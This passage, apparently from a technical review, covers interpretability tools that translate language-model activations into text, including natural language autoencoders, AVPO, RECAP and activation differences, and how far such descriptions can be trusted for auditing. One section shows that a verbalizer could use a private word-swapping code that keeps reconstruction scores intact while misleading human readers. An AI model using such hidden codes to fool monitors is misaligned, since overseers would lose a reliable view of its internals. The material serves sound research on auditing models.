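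In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) took descriptions by a publicly released NLA for Qwen2.5 7B and replaced one specific claim at a time with a false alternative, instead of deleting it. The reconstruction became noticeably worse for only about 2 percent of 1,517 claims. The true share is probably higher, because a related check found a topic only 28 percent of the time even though the activation contained it. Still, rewording a whole description hardly affected the reconstruction, while masking its content words ruined it, so the score depended mostly on the general subject.

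This leaves the verbalizer many opportunities to override the activation with its own knowledge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that it could in principle draw inferences beyond what the activation encodes. They speculate that it has less opportunity to do so than a model with the full text, because it receives only one activation. That may hold for conclusions that depend on many clues, such as whether a conversation is a test. For the Louvre, the name alone is enough to suggest Tuesday to both the verbalizer and the reconstructor, so the reward does little to train the verbalizer to check what this particular target believes.

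Editing a description and observing how the target model responds is a more direct test of what the words mean to the target. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 was asked for an odd number under a system prompt that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change to the activation. But the same edit might have worked even if the original activation had contained nothing about rewards, so the result is better evidence that the reconstructor matches words to directions that affect the target as expected than that any single description is accurate.

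### A perfect reconstruction can still mislead a reader

In October 2026, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* proved that no reconstruction score can certify that a reader will be able to tell true accounts from false ones. Suppose the verbalizer starts to write Thursday wherever it used to write Tuesday, and the other way round, and the reconstructor swaps the words back before it processes them. With AV for the verbalizer, AR for the reconstructor and σ for the swap,

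(AR ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV

The symbol ∘ means the step on the right happens first. The two swaps cancel, so every reconstruction score stays the same, but anyone reading the description now gets the wrong day.

The proof shows that a private code is possible, but not that trained NLAs use one. Their training begins with ordinary English, which makes such a code less likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that paraphrasing descriptions or translating them into French lowered the reconstruction score only slightly. But private codes did appear in Dingeto's small artificial models, whose reconstructions depended on false words.

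An NLA can also score well without any code while making mostly false claims. The study cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner, who started an NLA from deliberately implausible summaries. It explained 68 percent of the variance, compared with 70 percent for a normal NLA, but a language model judged only 0.7 percent of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6 percent for the normal one.

The study also measured how much a reader learns from real descriptions. For each of 96 conversations, a language model wrote short true accounts, for instance of what the user had asked for, and up to eight rivals to each that altered one or two claims. A second language model then acted as judge. It read the NLA's description of one activation near the end of the conversation and picked the account that fitted best. To allow for clues in the wording, it repeated the task with a description from another conversation.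 The score is

gain = (A − F) / (1 − F)

A is the share of rival accounts that the judge ranks below the true account when given the right description, counting ties as half. F is the same share when the judge is given the wrong description. For Qwen2.5 7B, A was 0.615 and F was 0.563, a gain of 12 percent. For Gemma 3 12B, tested on 93 conversations, the gain was about 25 percent. When the same judge read the conversation itself, the gain was between 92 and 100 percent.

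Part of the gap comes from the method, since a model that read the same conversations had screened the rival accounts and removed those it found hard to reject. When the rival accounts came from other conversations, the judge scored 0.86 using the descriptions for Qwen. The descriptions conveyed what a conversation was about but lost most of the details that separate a true account from a similar false one. An activation oracle's answers did no better, with a gain of 19 percent for Gemma, though the oracle received only the request "Describe this text." and read a layer it had not been trained on.

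This experiment measures lost detail and confabulation. It does not measure override, because the false accounts contained things absent from the conversation rather than things drawn from the decoder's own knowledge. The same method could test override if the conversation contradicted a well-known fact and one of the rival accounts included that fact.

### Separating reading from answering

An oracle reads an activation and answers a question in one step, so a wrong answer doesn't show whether the reading or the answering failed. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* splits these tasks between two models, in a method called AVPO. The first model receives the activation but no question, and writes out the text that the target model was reading. The second, whose weights are frozen, then answers questions from that text alone.

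The first model learns to reconstruct texts in the ordinary way, then trains on comparisons between eight versions it writes of each text. A judge scores how well each version supports answers to questions about the gist and the details, and a simple rule checks the version's names and numbers against the source. Training makes the model more likely to write the better versions and less likely to write the worse ones. With activations from Llama 3.1 8B, the best variant of AVPO scored 0.62 on questions about the text, compared with 0.49 for the best competing decoder.

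The largest change was in invented names. On 250 one-sentence clinical summaries, decoders trained to answer questions made up a patient's name in 87 to 99 percent of cases, while AVPO did so in 10 percent. AVPO gave the right name in only 3 percent of cases, and the others did so in 1 to 9 percent. AVPO mostly left the name out instead of inventing one, which is safer for an auditor but no more informative.

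The intermediate text only partly helps an auditor detect override. If the text says Thursday and the final answer is Tuesday, the auditor can see that the answering model overrode the text. If the text names no day, the answering model must have supplied it. But the first model, which writes the text, can also add "closed on Tuesdays" from its own knowledge.

AVPO also rewards text inversion, which means reconstructing the text the target read. An audit of beliefs needs to exclude that shortcut, so the method suits questions about what a target read but not about what it believes. For example, if a target that believes the Louvre closes on Thursdays reads "We met outside the Louvre", a reconstruction that adds the closing day departs from the source. Training therefore gives that reconstruction no advantage and may penalise it.

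### Training the target to be readable

Dingeto proposes changing the target instead of the decoder. The method, called RECAP, attaches simple linear classifiers to one of the target's layers during training and adds their errors to the usual loss:

L = L_text + w · L_heads

L_text measures how badly the target model predicts text, L_heads measures how badly the classifiers predict chosen content, such as which of 64 words appeared in the preceding text, and w sets the weight of L_heads. The target learns to keep this information where a linear probe can find it. With 64 words, any worsening in text prediction was too small to distinguish from zero.

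Dingeto tested this on Pythia 160M, a very small model. With RECAP, 44 percent of the words a newly trained verbalizer stated were true, compared with 6 percent without it. A separate probe read the same activations better than the verbalizer did, so Dingeto recommends using the probe to check the verbalizer's claims. The probe ranked a true claim above a false one 96.5 percent of the time with RECAP and 82.3 percent without it. Dingeto then inserted false words into the descriptions, choosing those that best preserved the reconstruction score. The probe still scored 95 percent on the RECAP model but fell to 51 percent, about chance, on the model without RECAP.

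These results concern confabulation about the input. The method could also help detect override, because a probe that finds Thursday in the activation would contradict a decoder that answers Tuesday. But the method covers only content that the developers chose in advance, and an auditor usually can't name the hidden belief beforehand. For words the developers had not chosen, the RECAP probe was no better than the ordinary one.

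Labels are another obstacle because a classifier for the closing day would need a label for what the target believes, which is harder to check than which words a text contains. If developers used the true day as the label, they would be training the target to represent Tuesday, whatever it otherwise believed. The benefit also fades within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning unless the classifiers stay in place, and researchers implant most falsehoods and secrets through fine-tuning.

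### Reading the difference between two models

Subtracting the original model's activation from the altered model's addresses override more directly. For a sentence about the Louvre, the subtraction should cancel most of what the two models share, including much of what identifies the museum, and ideally leave something like "Thursday instead of Tuesday". The decoder then receives less of the input that would trigger its own answer.

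That helps only if a decoder trained on whole activations can interpret a difference between them. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* tested this with word analogies, combining activations as in "king − man + woman" and giving the result to an NLA. When the activations came from the words themselves, the NLA's descriptions named the expected fourth word 80 to 87 percent of the time across four models. They almost never named the subtracted word, so subtracting activations does remove things from the descriptions.

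The researchers then trained two NLAs further, partly on differences from six models with different secret words, and gave an extra reward whenever a description contained the right secret. They tested these NLAs on seven models with other secrets. For Qwen2.5 7B, the share of descriptions that named the right word rose from 9.2 to 35.8 percent, while mentions of other models' words mostly stayed below 2 percent. For Gemma 3 12B, that share rose only from 5.9 to 10.0 percent. This training is similar to the remedy suggested earlier for oracles that learn to suppress a secret.

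Broader changes were harder to read. An auditing agent had to identify what was wrong with three models trained on harmful advice. It averaged 2.7 out of 5 with the original NLA's descriptions, 3.2 with an oracle's answers and 3.6 with a method that combines Patchscopes with other tools. An agent that could only question the models scored 1.8. The NLA's descriptions tended to start with remarks about genre and format, and the agent reading them mistook these remarks for the main finding.

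Of these remedies, subtraction addresses override most directly, but a decoder that still recognises the museum can answer "Tuesday" from its own knowledge. Tests with secret words and harmful advice don't show whether this happens, because the decoder has no stored answer that conflicts with them. A direct test would give activation differences, instead of whole activations, to the two decoders that give different answers about the Louvre. If subtraction works as intended, the prior effect should shrink and the reading effect should grow.
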